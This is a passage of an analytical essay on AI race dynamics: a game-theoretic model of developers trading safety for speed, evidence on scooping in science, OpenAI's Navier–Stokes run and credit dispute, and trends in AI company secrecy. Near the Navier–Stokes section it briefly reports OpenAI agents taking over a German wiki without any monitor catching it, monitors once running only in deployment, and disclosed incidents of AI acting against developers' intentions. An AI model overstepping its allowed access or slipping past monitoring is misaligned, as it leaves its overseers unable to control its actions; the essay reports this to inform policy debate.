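where r is the monthly discount rate (the cost of waiting for money), κ measures how much an earlier arrival helps in the contest, and π is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 percent, a κ of 7.5 percent and a π of one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent a month. Developers that followed a common rule would need only 0.25 percent.

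The difference has two causes. Each developer counts the danger to itself but ignores the same danger to the other two, which adds 0.5 points. The contest adds the other 7.5, because a developer that delays by a month could lose the prize, even though the delay would not change the prize's total value to the industry. If a month's delay would lower the danger by 2 percent, for example, all three developers would agree to it under a common rule, but none would delay on its own.

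The hurdle rises with the number of developers, from 5.0 percent with two to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Over the same range, the share of compute spent on capability research rises from 11 percent to 50 percent and then 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 53 percent to 75 percent and then 81 percent. These figures assume that each new developer brings its own compute and that adding one does not by itself make the industry more dangerous at a given research share. If each new developer also adds danger, developers may slow down somewhat, but total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

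*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models companies as dividing a fixed pool of resources. More competitors still mean more danger, because the industry moves resources from safety to speed. A fixed pool is probably closer to the truth over a year or two, when chip supply limits everyone, and growing compute is closer over a decade. The effect has the same direction in both models, which is some reassurance, but both assume that being first matters a great deal.

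### Which policies slow the race in the model

The common rule cuts the probability of catastrophe far more than any single developer can. The table shows Gan's results for three developers.

| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None: all three race | 75% |
| One developer slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| All raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of compute | 54% |
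| Arriving early helps half as much | 49% |
| A common rule that may delay arrival by at most 12 months | 47% |
| A common rule with no limit on delay | 6% |

When one developer slows down, its rivals cut capability research from 50 to 35 percent of compute. Even so, the restraint has only about a quarter of the effect that the common rule would. More safety research also helps, but developers offset part of the gain by raising capability research from 50 to 75 percent of compute, again the maximum possible. The same safety research under a common rule would reduce the risk to about 4 percent.

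This is also Gan's objection to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check that they work, an external auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord is voluntary and doesn't address development speed. In the model, it may lower the risk by improving safety work, but each developer still gains as much as before by going faster.

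In the model, publishing all capability findings immediately works as well as the common rule because no developer can get ahead. Each developer's research also moves every developer forward, so each one takes account of all the danger its own work adds. If a company kept some research private, part of the race would return. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, who would benefit from publication.

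The Armstrong result that more information is dangerous concerns a different kind of information. In the Armstrong model, teams learn how far apart they are but the gap stays the same, whereas in Gan's they share their methods, which closes the gap. If both models are roughly right, companies that announce their results but hide their methods are practicing the more dangerous kind of openness, because they reveal the gap without closing it. Sharing can also be part of a bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, another model of rival powers, describes a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees in return not to pursue one kind of technology.

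### How far to trust the numbers

Gan presents the calibration as a scenario, not a forecast. The 75 percent probability of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and reflect its judgment. Gan also assumes that racing developers spend half of their compute on capability research, then chooses a strength for the contest that produces that figure. Citing the model as evidence that the contest is strong would therefore be circular. In the model, impatience and indifference to rivals' losses would not be enough to explain such a fast race at that level of danger.

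They might be if the danger were lower. If racing carries a 25 percent risk, the hurdle falls from 8.3 to 1.7 percent, and a common rule lowers the risk to 4 percent. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the calibration breaks down, because developers would spend more than half of their compute on capability research even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not for a full-speed takeoff, when the risk should be higher, but they show that the contest could matter much less than it does in the main scenario.

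The benefit of delay also depends on the uncertain assumption that safety researchers make steady progress if they have more time. Gan chose the rate of progress so that a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent, again using a judgment by the AI Futures Project. If safety research made no progress, delay would only add months of exposure to dangerous models, and developers would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

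### Customers, liability and self-preservation

Customers play little part in any of these models. Gan leaves sales during the takeoff out of the calculation, and in the Armstrong model precautions only slow a team down. In *AI Arms Race*, a discussion of that model on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that teams have to make their AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world. An AI that deletes a customer's files, for example, is both unsafe and a bad product.

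In the example of the two developers, suppose customers notice when a company skips testing, which cuts the prize's value to that company from 100 to 60. If its rival tests, skipping gives the company a 70 percent chance of 60, worth 42 on average, while testing is worth 50. If its rival skips too, both choices are worth 30, but skipping still adds to the risk of disaster. Testing is now the better choice whatever the rival does.

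Liability raises the developer's own loss from a disaster. If a disaster would do 10,000 worth of damage and the developer had to pay for all of it, skipping would cost 500 in expected damages for a gain of 20. But a company worth 300 can lose at most 300, which reduces its expected loss to 15, so skipping is still profitable. Liability should therefore do more to prevent harms that a company could afford to pay for than to prevent a catastrophe.

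If a catastrophe could destroy a company or kill the people who run it, they have a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the courts. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down for this reason when the danger is high. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to countries and argues that self-interest could lead them to a moratorium, because losing control of a superintelligent AI would threaten both the country that developed it and its rival. The paper mainly compares a complete pause with a race that it assumes carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe.

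Self-interest may still fail to stop a race when the market is large. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, companies keep racing above a critical market size even though each expects to lose by succeeding. Stopping alone would not protect a company from the disaster if another carried on.

Customers are better at rewarding safety when the failures it prevents are easy to notice, such as a model making things up or breaking their software. Daily use does not reveal a 5 percent chance of disaster, and a product may work just as well if the company skipped the relevant tests. To reward testing, customers would need to see what the company tested and what it found, so a company that withholds its results weakens the commercial incentive to test.

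## Does the fear of being scooped make researchers and AI companies rush?

Scientists feared being scooped long before AI companies existed, and the best evidence of how that fear affects their work comes from structural biology. Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between teams to be first, involving about 5 percent of the field's projects between 1999 and 2017. Because both teams had already finished, the losers missed only the credit for being first.

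That credit is worth less than scientists think. Scooped projects are only 2.6 percent less likely to be published, but they are nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, which explains most of their lost citations. Five years after being scooped, scientists are about 6 percent less likely to be adding structures to the database, and their later work receives 20 percent fewer citations (34 percent fewer for newcomers).

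When a little-known team scoops a famous laboratory, the laboratory still receives 54 percent of the two papers' citations, compared with 65 percent when it publishes first.

Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27 percent, and the resulting loss of citations at 59 percent. The measured figures are about 3 percent and 21 percent. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of 16 percent of a paper's citations from the scientists' estimates, about 25 times the 0.6 percent calculated from the measured figures. Hill says in Kellogg Insight (2025) that scientists think the consequences are catastrophic when they probably aren't.

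Scientists who are this worried have a reason to hurry. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) tested whether they do, and whether their work suffers. They ranked proteins by how many citations each structure was likely to attract, using only what scientists knew before they started. Proteins at the 90th percentile were 60 percent more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the higher-ranked structures more than two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly enough to move a structure from the middle of the field to the bottom quarter. The database scores quality with objective measures of how well a structure fits the experimental data.

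Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to work on. Hill and Stein tested this by looking at government-funded groups whose job is to fill gaps in the database. These groups care less about being first, and about 20 percent of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent for everyone else. If difficulty were the explanation, quality should have dropped just as much for important proteins in these groups' work, but the drop was smaller. In a separate survey experiment across several fields, researchers who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks.

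The damage was mostly financial. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again, at about $120,000 each, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. A company that rushes to deploy an AI model can also correct many of its mistakes later, but it could not undo a catastrophe.

### How a rumour led to an 88-hour run

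The best-documented case of scooping by an AI company concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, or "blow up", where its speed grows without limit. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The official description allows four answers: proving statement A or B would show that flows stay smooth, while proving C or D would show that a flow can blow up even when the outside force on it is smooth.

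Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that both sides in the dispute built on the work of two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. By 2023 they had combined an infinite sequence of well-behaved solutions to show that a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, blows up under an irregular force. To win the prize, somebody had to show that the Navier–Stokes equations also blow up, but under a smooth force.

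Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on this programme for about a year. Buckmaster says the collaboration was private, with no official involvement from either employer, and that he paid for his group's AI tools from his research funds. They used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, and put all their drafts into Codex. Progress was slow until August 15, 2026, when they got a proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. A week later they verified it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The AI-written proof was almost unreadable, and they wanted to spend weeks rewriting it before they told anyone.

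On Tuesday, September 1, researchers at OpenAI heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. The company set out that day to test an internal model, which it had been training since August 28, on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. OpenAI says it did so because of the rumours and a jump in the model's performance. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote that the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that "we were curious if ours could do it too".

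The rumours were badly wrong. Alpöge did work at Anthropic, but he and Buckmaster had not solved even one Millennium problem. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace the story, and eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026) reproduces his posts. He had heard it through friends from OpenAI employees. None of the employees spreading it could trace it to anyone outside the company, so OpenAI may have been reacting partly to its own staff's gossip.

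OpenAI's system ran many copies of the model, called agents, which worked in parallel and sent one another messages. They could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that Navier–Stokes flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove that they can break down. Agents also worked on easier problems. In one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up without any outside force.

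Because of that success, OpenAI concentrated on Navier–Stokes. It moved agents from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler proof, and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas from group to group. Partway through, it replaced the model with a version that had trained longer. By Saturday, September 5, about 88 hours after the first launch, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had proved statements C and D. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, spent another 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and checking it.

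The agents produced about 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) on all the problems, including 130 billion on Navier–Stokes. Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The Navier–Stokes share is $6.5 million, which fits an estimate of several million dollars by Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics team. This would be an enormous sum for two academics, but OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute this year, so $15 million is less than three hours' spending. A company that can afford so much compute can act on a rumour without being sure it is true.

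Buckmaster had heard the rumour too, and guessed it was about him. On September 3 he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI to say that the work was private, that he and Alpöge were confident in it and that they would post it soon. The mathematician answered the same day that details would help the two sides "avoid competing here", and offered free compute. In the reply as Buckmaster quotes it, the mathematician did not mention that OpenAI's agents had already been at work for two days, and may not have known.

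On Sunday, September 6, after its proof had been checked, OpenAI asked Buckmaster for a call that day. It says it believed that the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, and that it wanted to announce the results together and recognise the pair's priority. Buckmaster spoke twice with Bubeck and the other mathematician, and turned down both of their proposals. Under the first, OpenAI would publish its Navier–Stokes proof the day after the pair published their Euler result. Under the second, Buckmaster alone would write the Navier–Stokes paper and acknowledge that OpenAI's model had found the proof.

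Buckmaster then abandoned the plan to rewrite. According to Scientific American, he posted the Euler result and two related ones at 11:58 p.m. on Monday, September 7, along with his account of the calls. He apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop", and blamed outside pressure. OpenAI published its proof on Tuesday.

The pair's papers are the clearest example of rushed work in this story, and they fit what Hill and Stein found in biology. Lean had already confirmed the theorem, so rushing made the explanation worse but didn't affect the result. The explanation matters too, because mathematicians learn methods from proofs they can read. On September 3, before either side had published, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a company might use enormous compute to solve Navier–Stokes in secret and add almost nothing to mathematics.

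### What the two sides dispute

Nobody disputes that the rumour prompted OpenAI's effort, or that the pair had their Euler proof first, but accounts of the September 6 conversations differ. Bubeck answered Buckmaster in posts on September 8, which TNW summarised in *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. No independent body has examined either version.

| Subject | Buckmaster alleges | Bubeck or OpenAI replies |
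|---|---|---|
| Human help | Bubeck claimed "very little human input", but a whole team had worked on the problem | The team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and could not contribute meaningfully to the mathematics |
| Authorship | Bubeck said twice that he wanted Alpöge removed | Bubeck said it would be simpler if Alpöge did not work at Anthropic, but never asked to remove him from his own work |
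| Going public | When Buckmaster said he would do so, the answer was "Why would you ruin your career?" | Bubeck apologises for the remark and says he withdrew it immediately. He also says Buckmaster threatened him with unfounded accusations |
| Anthropic's role | The collaboration was purely personal | The pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on the Euler proof |

Both accounts of human help could be accurate, because the agents could have done all the mathematics even though OpenAI's staff chose the problems, moved agents and passed ideas between groups. But calling this "very little human input" understated the steering and made the model look more independent than it was.

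Buckmaster's and Bubeck's accounts of the authorship dispute differ less than the headlines suggest. Both describe a proposal for Buckmaster to write up OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, and Bubeck agrees that he saw Alpöge's employer as an obstacle. Bubeck denies trying to take Alpöge's name off Buckmaster and Alpöge's own Euler paper, but Buckmaster does not clearly accuse him of that. Even by Bubeck's account, accepting the proposal would have meant Buckmaster writing the most famous paper in his field without Alpöge, who had worked with him for a year.

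Bubeck explains that he thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of OpenAI's work. He also wanted to let the pair use the internal model to get from Euler to Navier–Stokes themselves, but didn't know how to do that without giving OpenAI's technology to a competitor. Protecting a commercial secret therefore got in the way of a fairly generous scientific offer.

OpenAI was willing to give up a lot of the credit. Altman says it offered to let the pair publish first and to suggest that they receive the prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the $1 million, and says it published to report on its models' progress. The company seems to have cared more about showing that its model could do this, which is closer to advertising, than about priority in mathematics. Willison similarly thinks OpenAI took a chance to show off its latest model without thinking hard about how it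 would look.

### Can researchers trust AI tools with unpublished work?

Buckmaster asked during the calls whether OpenAI's model had trained on the Codex sessions that contained the pair's drafts. He was told that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and, he says, got no answer.

In its published account, OpenAI denies outright that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, or that anyone accessed specific user data to solve the problem. On training, it says it "cannot rule out that de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, though it calls this unlikely. De-identifying data, which means removing details that reveal whose it is, protects a person's privacy but does little to protect an idea, because a proof is just as useful without its author's name.

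Such data can routinely enter training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* explains that the company may train on what people type into the personal versions of ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. Opting out applies to new conversations, so a researcher who realises after six months that a project is valuable may be too late to protect the early drafts. OpenAI does not train on enterprise customers' data by default, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). TNW notes that nobody has established which products and plans the pair used, or whether their data was eligible for training.

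The dates don't rule out that the model learned the pair's argument from their drafts, since the pair had their Euler proof almost two weeks before OpenAI began training it. The mathematics provides some evidence against this. A model that had learned their argument would most likely have reproduced their Euler proof, but its agents proved a different Euler result, one without an outside force, by what Bubeck calls totally different means.

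The Navier–Stokes proof is harder to judge. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that it followed a method similar to the pair's, while Altman thinks the approaches "appear to be different". Buckmaster became suspicious on hearing that OpenAI's proof used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else trying that. But OpenAI says it assigned agents to every version of the problem, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers were public. If both proofs drew on those papers, that could explain the resemblance without any leak.

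OpenAI might also have learned from the rumour where to look. Alpöge had received tips that somebody had passed information about the pair's progress to the company. The economist Kevin Bryan thought that OpenAI had partly followed rumours about a promising strategy, though he called it unfair to suggest that it had trained on the pair's work. But Glazer later heard that, in the original rumour, Claude had proved that Navier–Stokes flows always stay smooth. OpenAI's agents found the opposite, so that version would have pointed them in the wrong direction.

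On this evidence, OpenAI probably did not get its proof from the pair's drafts. Buckmaster says he does not know whether the company used their data and is not accusing anyone. Outsiders cannot check, because OpenAI holds the training data and the agents' logs. OpenAI says it offered to let the pair see all its prompts, which would help show how people steered the agents but not what the model had learned in training.

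Researchers have to decide whether to use AI tools without knowing how the companies will use their data. Willison asks how likely it is that his work in ChatGPT on a famous problem will help a later model solve it for somebody else, and complains that AI companies never explain what "improving" a model with his data means in practice. The risk may be tiny for any one user. But a mathematician who avoids the best tools will fall behind colleagues who use them, and using them means trusting a company that may decide to work on the same problem with 10,000 agents.

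### Was it only a quarrel over credit?

There is a good case that the Navier–Stokes dispute has nothing to do with safety. The agents were doing pure mathematics, and a computer checked their answer. OpenAI did not release the model, and there is no evidence that the run harmed anyone, except perhaps the two mathematicians whose announcement it spoiled. The rumour did not make OpenAI build a more capable model either, since training had begun four days earlier. Strictly speaking, this was scooping, not racing. A company with a much stronger model would probably have tried it on famous problems within weeks anyway.

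The rumour did affect when OpenAI ran the model and what it aimed at. Because of an unconfirmed story about a competitor, the company started a very large run of a system that had been training for only four days, which it could not yet have known well. Training continued during the run, and OpenAI started using a newer version before the first had finished. The hurry cost a few million dollars and lost the company some goodwill. It would be much more dangerous if a company heard a rumour that a rival's AI could automate AI research, and responded by giving its own newest model more freedom or computing power than it had tested the model for.

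OpenAI says that it applied the same strict safeguards throughout, including monitoring and isolation, as in all its evaluations of frontier models. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, adds that the model ran on high-security clusters without live web access. These are sensible precautions for 10,000 agents that can write and run code. If OpenAI took all of them, it changed its schedule because of the rumour but did not lower its safety standards.

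How reassuring this is depends on how good the usual safeguards were. Brown also said that OpenAI's monitors used to run only during deployment, not during evaluations. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reports that no monitoring system caught an earlier incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki, and that the company stayed quiet about it. Brown's remark suggests that OpenAI has since extended its monitoring. There is no public evidence that OpenAI skipped a check to start on September 1, but all the evidence that it didn't comes from the company itself.

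The rivalry also made OpenAI more open in one respect. On September 8, only 11 days after training began, the public learned what the new model could do. It might have waited much longer if OpenAI had had no competitor to respond to. Alex Gerko, who funds a prize for AI in mathematics, would rather the companies stopped competing over who can use the most compute on an unreleased model to solve an old problem. If they did, mathematicians would have more time to write readable proofs, but everyone else might learn later what the models can do.

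The episode makes secrecy both harder and more tempting for researchers. Buckmaster and Alpöge kept their proof to themselves, but a garbled report that it existed was enough to prompt a competitor to start work. Willison sees a parallel in computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone's agents to find it. A team that expects this has to hide even the fact that it is making progress, or publish before the work is ready.

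## Have AI developers become more secretive, and is competition the cause?

In the 2010s, AI companies often published enough for a rival to copy their best work. When Google researchers described the transformer in 2017, they gave the size of their models, named the training data and released code. They also reported that the largest model took three and a half days to train on one machine with eight chips. OpenAI was still fairly open in 2020. Its paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and a breakdown of its training data, although the company sold access to the model rather than releasing it.

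OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave test scores but no model size, hardware, data or training method. The company cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for withholding these details. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the bigger reason for the time being, though he expected safety to matter more later. He also said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

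Google DeepMind became more guarded too. In 2021 it published the code for AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, along with the paper. In May 2024 it published a paper on AlphaFold 3, which its sister company Isomorphic Labs was using to look for drugs, but withheld the code. Scientists protested, and DeepMind released the code six months later for academic use.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a broader change at DeepMind, based on interviews with seven current and former researchers. They described tougher reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Two people said researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher said they could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper now. A person close to DeepMind responded that the company still published hundreds of papers a year, and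 that the new rules spared researchers from working on papers it would never approve.

The newspaper's sources also said the reviews had contributed to some departures, and a former researcher called being unable to publish a career killer. That is plausible, since scientists often accept lower pay to be able to publish. But the rules were introduced while rivals were hiring aggressively. Microsoft alone had hired more than 20 people from DeepMind by July 2025, so a rise in departures after the rules changed would not by itself show that the rules caused it.

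### What the Transparency Index shows

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the best attempt to measure disclosure across companies. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions about what went into its main model, what the model can do, and how people use it. A company gets a point for disclosing something, whether or not its conduct is good.

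| Edition | Companies | Average | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 36 | 40 | 48 |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 51 | 47 | 49 |
| December 2025 | 13 | about 40 | 46 | 41 | 35 |

Much of the sharp fall after 2024 comes from changes in the list of companies. The 2025 edition added some very secretive ones, such as xAI and the image company Midjourney, which scored 14 each. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell less, from 55 to 49. The researchers also rewrote many of the questions in 2025. In 2024 they had asked companies to submit their own reports for the first time, which prompted several to disclose things they had never published.

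Anthropic, Google and OpenAI averaged 41 out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, 49 in 2024 and 41 again in 2025. These scores give little evidence that the companies have become steadily more secretive since 2023, though the index started too late to measure the change between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Of the three, OpenAI declined most clearly. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their compute, and the use and effects of their models.

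A company can release its model's weights and still score poorly. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 in 2025 without a technical report, and Meta's score fell from 60 to 31. IBM, which is not at the frontier, scored 95.

### Did OpenAI hoard mathematical proofs?

For most of 2026, OpenAI published its models' mathematics fairly freely. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) contains its attempts at all ten problems in a research-level challenge. In May, the company published an unreleased model's disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a question in geometry. In August, it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which it described as "a selection of ten results", wording that suggests there were others.

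After the Navier–Stokes announcement, it became clear that the company had many more results. On September 15, Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who used to work at OpenAI, wrote in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that AI had solved Navier–Stokes and "dozens of other longstanding open math problems". Some of those solutions were presumably already public.

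Six days later, OpenAI gave a higher number, writing in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. It added that staff were discussing how best to tell mathematicians. OpenAI had already contacted several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent body, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members are unpaid. One member, Hairer (2026), says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that OpenAI contacted the mathematicians in response to a public protest by people in their field.

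AGMAI asked mathematicians what OpenAI should do and received more than 600 replies. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, published on September 29, 2026, it recommended that companies release significant results responsibly and asked them to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use.

OpenAI released 372 results a week later, on October 6. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026) reports that they included a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, though none solved a Millennium Prize Problem. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) links to several of the papers, and their file names include dates. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to some problems, is dated September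 23, and a paper on quantum computing is dated October 5, the day before the release.

OpenAI therefore held at least 100 results for 15 days or more after announcing that they existed. During that time, mathematicians knew that OpenAI might have an answer to their own problem, but not whether it did. The delay is weak evidence of hoarding, because it was much shorter than DeepMind's embargo and OpenAI spent part of it waiting for advice from mathematicians.

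A different group of mathematicians, the Association for Human Mathematics, would have preferred that OpenAI not do the work at all. Its *AHM Statement on OpenAI’s October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026) accused the company of disregarding AGMAI's request to stop. Aaronson replied that anyone may solve mathematical problems, even a hated corporation.

### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI disclosed far less about how it got the results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that only ten of the 372 results came with the prompts OpenAI had given the model, and the same ten came with summaries of the model's reasoning. About 42 percent had a complete proof in Lean, which lets outsiders check a result without trusting OpenAI, as long as the formal statement matches the original problem. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14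 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

The company did disclose that it had tried about 4,000 problems, which means the model produced a result for about 9 percent of them. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45 percent. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, but the gap shows why reporting failures matters, since someone who sees only a list of solved problems cannot tell whether the model solves half of what it tries or a tenth.

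OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* also estimates that the average result took compute equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues put the cost of that very roughly at $100 to $1,000, so all 372 results would have cost between $37,000 and $372,000, not counting failed attempts. Many university departments could afford that, unlike the roughly $15 million behind the Navier–Stokes effort, but they didn't have the model, which OpenAI said it was working to release.

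A published proof can still be hard to understand. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who has worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for much of her career and is married to Aaronson, found OpenAI's paper impossible to read without help from AI. According to Aaronson, almost none of the proofs appeared to have been understood by any human yet.

A month earlier, Peter Woit, who teaches mathematics at Columbia University, had complained in *A Modest Proposal* (2026) that companies announced results without any information about how they had achieved them. According to Woit, the rumour about Anthropic first appeared on September 4, three days after OpenAI says it began its run. OpenAI's staff may have heard the rumour privately before then.

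Scientists made the same complaint in July 2025, when an unreleased OpenAI model scored 35 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad problems, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists graded the proofs, but The Decoder reported criticism that OpenAI had said too little about the model's design, training data and costs. The October release was a modest improvement because it included compute estimates, the number of attempts and a few prompts.

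### Where companies have become more open

Developers now publish much more about risks and intended behaviour than they did when they were sharing their training methods. The transformer paper had no system card, whereas Anthropic's card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, was 43 pages long, and its card for Claude 4, three months later, was 120. Since 2024, OpenAI has published its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, and Anthropic publishes a similar document called a constitution. Last Week in AI (2026) reported that in September 2026 OpenAI disclosed nine misalignment incidents, in which its AI acted against its developers' intentions.

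Some companies also release more models than before. In August 2025 OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since 2019. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 and a detailed account of how it trained the model. When R1 appeared in January 2025, it came close to OpenAI's best public model. Like Amazon and Moonshot, DeepSeek was behind the leaders when it published this information.

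Anthropic has released a great deal of evidence with its mathematics. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge included 17.4 million lines of Lean code when he released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

Rivalry may even have sped up publication that month. On November 23 Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the P versus NP problem. It concerns how many additions and multiplications a computer needs to calculate the permanent of an n-by-n table of numbers. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, according to Aaronson (2026) in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Anthropic proved that the number of operations grows at least as fast as an exponential of (log n)^(4/3), while OpenAI proved a weaker bound, with 5/4 in place of 4/3. The timing suggests that OpenAI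 already had its proof and published it to avoid looking beaten, although it could be a coincidence. Without a competitor, OpenAI might have kept working on a stronger bound.

Since 2020, companies have become more secretive about how they build frontier models and more open about the models' risks and achievements. An outsider may now learn more about whether a model is dangerous, but will learn much less about how to reproduce it.

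### Four possible causes

Competition grew over the same years that models became more dangerous, authors began to sue AI companies, and AI began to produce more research than people could write up. We can't separate these possible causes of secrecy by timing alone. Comparing what companies withhold with what they publish helps, because each cause should produce a different pattern.

| Cause | What companies should withhold | Which companies, and when | Fit with the record |
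|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger competition | Methods that rivals could copy | Leaders, while they have an advantage to protect | Good for training methods, poor for old secrets |
| Greater danger | Dangerous models, and instructions for building them | Any company with such a model, as abilities grow | Partial |
| Legal caution | Training data and anything else useful in a lawsuit | Any company at risk of a lawsuit, even one that gives its weights away | Good for data, poor for the rest |
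| Too much work to write up | Recent results that take effort to explain | The most productive companies, until they clear the backlog | Good for the delay in publishing proofs, poor for prompts |

The most direct evidence supports competition as a cause. OpenAI gave it as a reason for secrecy in 2023, and Sutskever called it a bigger reason than safety. DeepMind's embargo also fits this explanation, because it covered strategic papers on generative AI, where Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI. A rule designed mainly to prevent harm would more likely have singled out research on dangerous biology or hacking.

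When OpenAI published the GPT-4 report in March 2023, it had no close rival in language models, but it had a lead that many companies wanted to close, and secrecy is most useful to a company in that position. Competition is a weaker explanation for why the secrecy lasts so long. OpenAI had still not disclosed GPT-4's size when it removed the model from ChatGPT in April 2025, by which time several rivals had matched or passed it. A few old details might still have helped a competitor, but habit is at least as likely an explanation.

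Fear of misuse explains some decisions to withhold research well. In February 2019, OpenAI held back the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It published the model's design and size, released larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and released the full model that November. With GPT-4 it did roughly the opposite, selling access to the model while hiding how it had built it. There is still a safety argument for this, because a company can monitor its own customers but not a rival that copies its training methods and leaves out the safeguards. That argument applies to training details, but it is much harder to see how publishing the other 362 mathematical prompts would help anyone cause harm.

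Fear of lawsuits probably explains much of developers' silence about training data. In February 2023 Meta named the training data for its first Llama model, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors who sued Meta that July relied on this disclosure. Eleven days after they filed, Meta released Llama 2 and described its data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. Meta was giving away the weights, so it was hardly trying to keep a good model from rivals, though they could also have used the data recipe. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books, which gave every developer another reason to say little about data. Lawsuits do not explain why companies hide the number of parameters or the amount of compute. The law also now limits secrecy, since California and the European Union require developers to publish some information.

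The volume of new work is the best explanation for OpenAI's September backlog. The company went from ten results in August to 372 in October, and mathematicians had no established way to receive hundreds of papers that nobody had read. If OpenAI had wanted to keep the results for itself, it would not have announced them or asked for advice on releasing them. But a shortage of time cannot explain the missing prompts, which already existed as text. Copying 372 of them into a public folder would take far less work than writing 372 papers. Competition is a more likely reason, since rivals can learn from prompts how to get the most out of a model.

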